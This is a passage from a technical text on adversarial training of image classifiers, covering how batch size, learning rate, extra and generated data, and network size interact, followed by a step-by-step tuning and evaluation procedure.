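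Some settings also have to change together. Pang and colleagues found that raising the batch size from 128 to 512 with a WideResNet-34-10 lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.6% to 50.2%. When they also raised the learning rate fourfold, accuracy fell only to 55.5%. Gowal and colleagues found that training at a larger perturbation budget closed most of the gap between ordinary PGD training and TRADES. With the extra images, the larger budget helped PGD training slightly but made TRADES less robust.

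It is hard to predict whether separate gains will add up. Pang and colleagues combined label smoothing with a smoother activation function and gained only 0.8 points on the smaller network and 0.4 on the larger one. Gowal and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-20 from 52.9% to 56.8% by combining TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a batch size of 512. This gain of 3.9 points is close to the sum of the separate gains in the table above, which is 4.1 points.

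### Network size and generated data

Adding more images helps only if they are similar enough to the original ones. Gowal and colleagues took extra images from a collection of 80 million small photographs, labeled them with an ordinary classifier, and kept those it was most confident about. Robust accuracy was 57.3% with 200,000 of these images, 59.1% with 500,000 and 58.9% with a million. Raising the share of extra images in each batch from 50% to 70% improved robust accuracy by about a percentage point.

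Generated images avoid the limited supply. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, measured by how closely their statistics match those of real images. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the formula gives the best balance between N and D for any compute budget.

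If the generated images are good and the compute budget grows tenfold, the network should be about three times as large and train on about three times as many images. With the worst images tested, the network should be more than five times as large but train on less than twice as many images, because more bad images add little.

Earlier work had used networks that were too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute as the previous record holder, but trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. It reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point higher, and takes much less compute to run. A network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same predicted loss.

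All of these models trained on PGD-10, so the formula doesn't show whether ten steps are a good use of compute. Gowal and colleagues' results with extra images allow a rough estimate. Using four steps instead of ten lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points and would free enough compute for a network about 2.2 times as large. Making the network 1.5 times as wide, which increases its size by about that factor of 2.2, gained 1.4 points. If the two effects add up, the exchange loses 1.5 points, so ten steps look reasonable. None of these studies trained the larger network with four steps, and using the freed compute for better images might change the answer.

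### A tuning procedure

The following procedure uses these results to compare choices fairly.

1. Fix the threat before training anything: the norm, the perturbation budget, and what the attacker knows. Set the lowest acceptable clean accuracy as well, because many settings gain robustness by giving it up.
2. Time a few hundred updates of ordinary training, full PGD training and random selection on the real hardware. Set the budget in hours, and count the time for scoring, warm-up and any extra classifier.
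3. Tune the baseline's weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs. A weak baseline makes any new method look good.
4. Add controls that take the same time. For a selection rule, these are a random subset of the same size, every image attacked with fewer steps, and full PGD training for fewer epochs.
5. Vary one choice at a time, then the pairs most likely to interact, such as adversarial share with attack steps, or perturbation budget with the type of loss. Retune the learning rate and weight decay for the best few candidates.
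6. Repeat the baseline and the finalists with several random seeds.
7. Choose among them with a strong attack on held-out images, and use the test set only once, at the end.

Varying choices separately saves much computation. With four choices and three values for each, testing every combination three times takes 243 runs. Testing the choices one at a time, and then two of the pairs in full, takes 51. Gowal and colleagues needed an hour and a half for a standard run on 32 processor cores built for machine learning. At that speed, the shorter search takes about 77 hours and the full search about 365. The shorter search can miss three or four settings that work only together.

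The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With Gowal and colleagues' σ of 0.23 and three runs each, differences below about 0.4 points could easily be due to chance. For AGAT with 30% of CIFAR-10 images attacked, σ was 1.2, so the threshold rises to about 2 points.

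The held-out set also has to be large enough. Gowal and colleagues used 1,024 images to decide when to stop training. At 50% accuracy, the standard error with that many images is 1.6 percentage points. Testing every model on the same images reduces the error in comparisons, but several thousand images are safer for choosing between settings that differ by only one point.

The attack used for the final choice should differ from the one used in training. Gowal and colleagues trained one model on PGD examples that minimise the margin instead of maximising cross-entropy. Its accuracy was higher than the standard model's under a 40-step attack of the same kind (54.7% against 53.9%), but lower under their stronger set of attacks (48.8% against 50.8%). A large network they trained with MART scored 71.1% under PGD-20 and 60.6% under the stronger attacks. Running the stronger attacks on every checkpoint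 would take too long, so they chose checkpoints using 40-step PGD and ran the stronger set only on the chosen models. When the finalists include methods that change the loss or the weighting, the developer should test all of them with the stronger attacks on held-out images before picking one.
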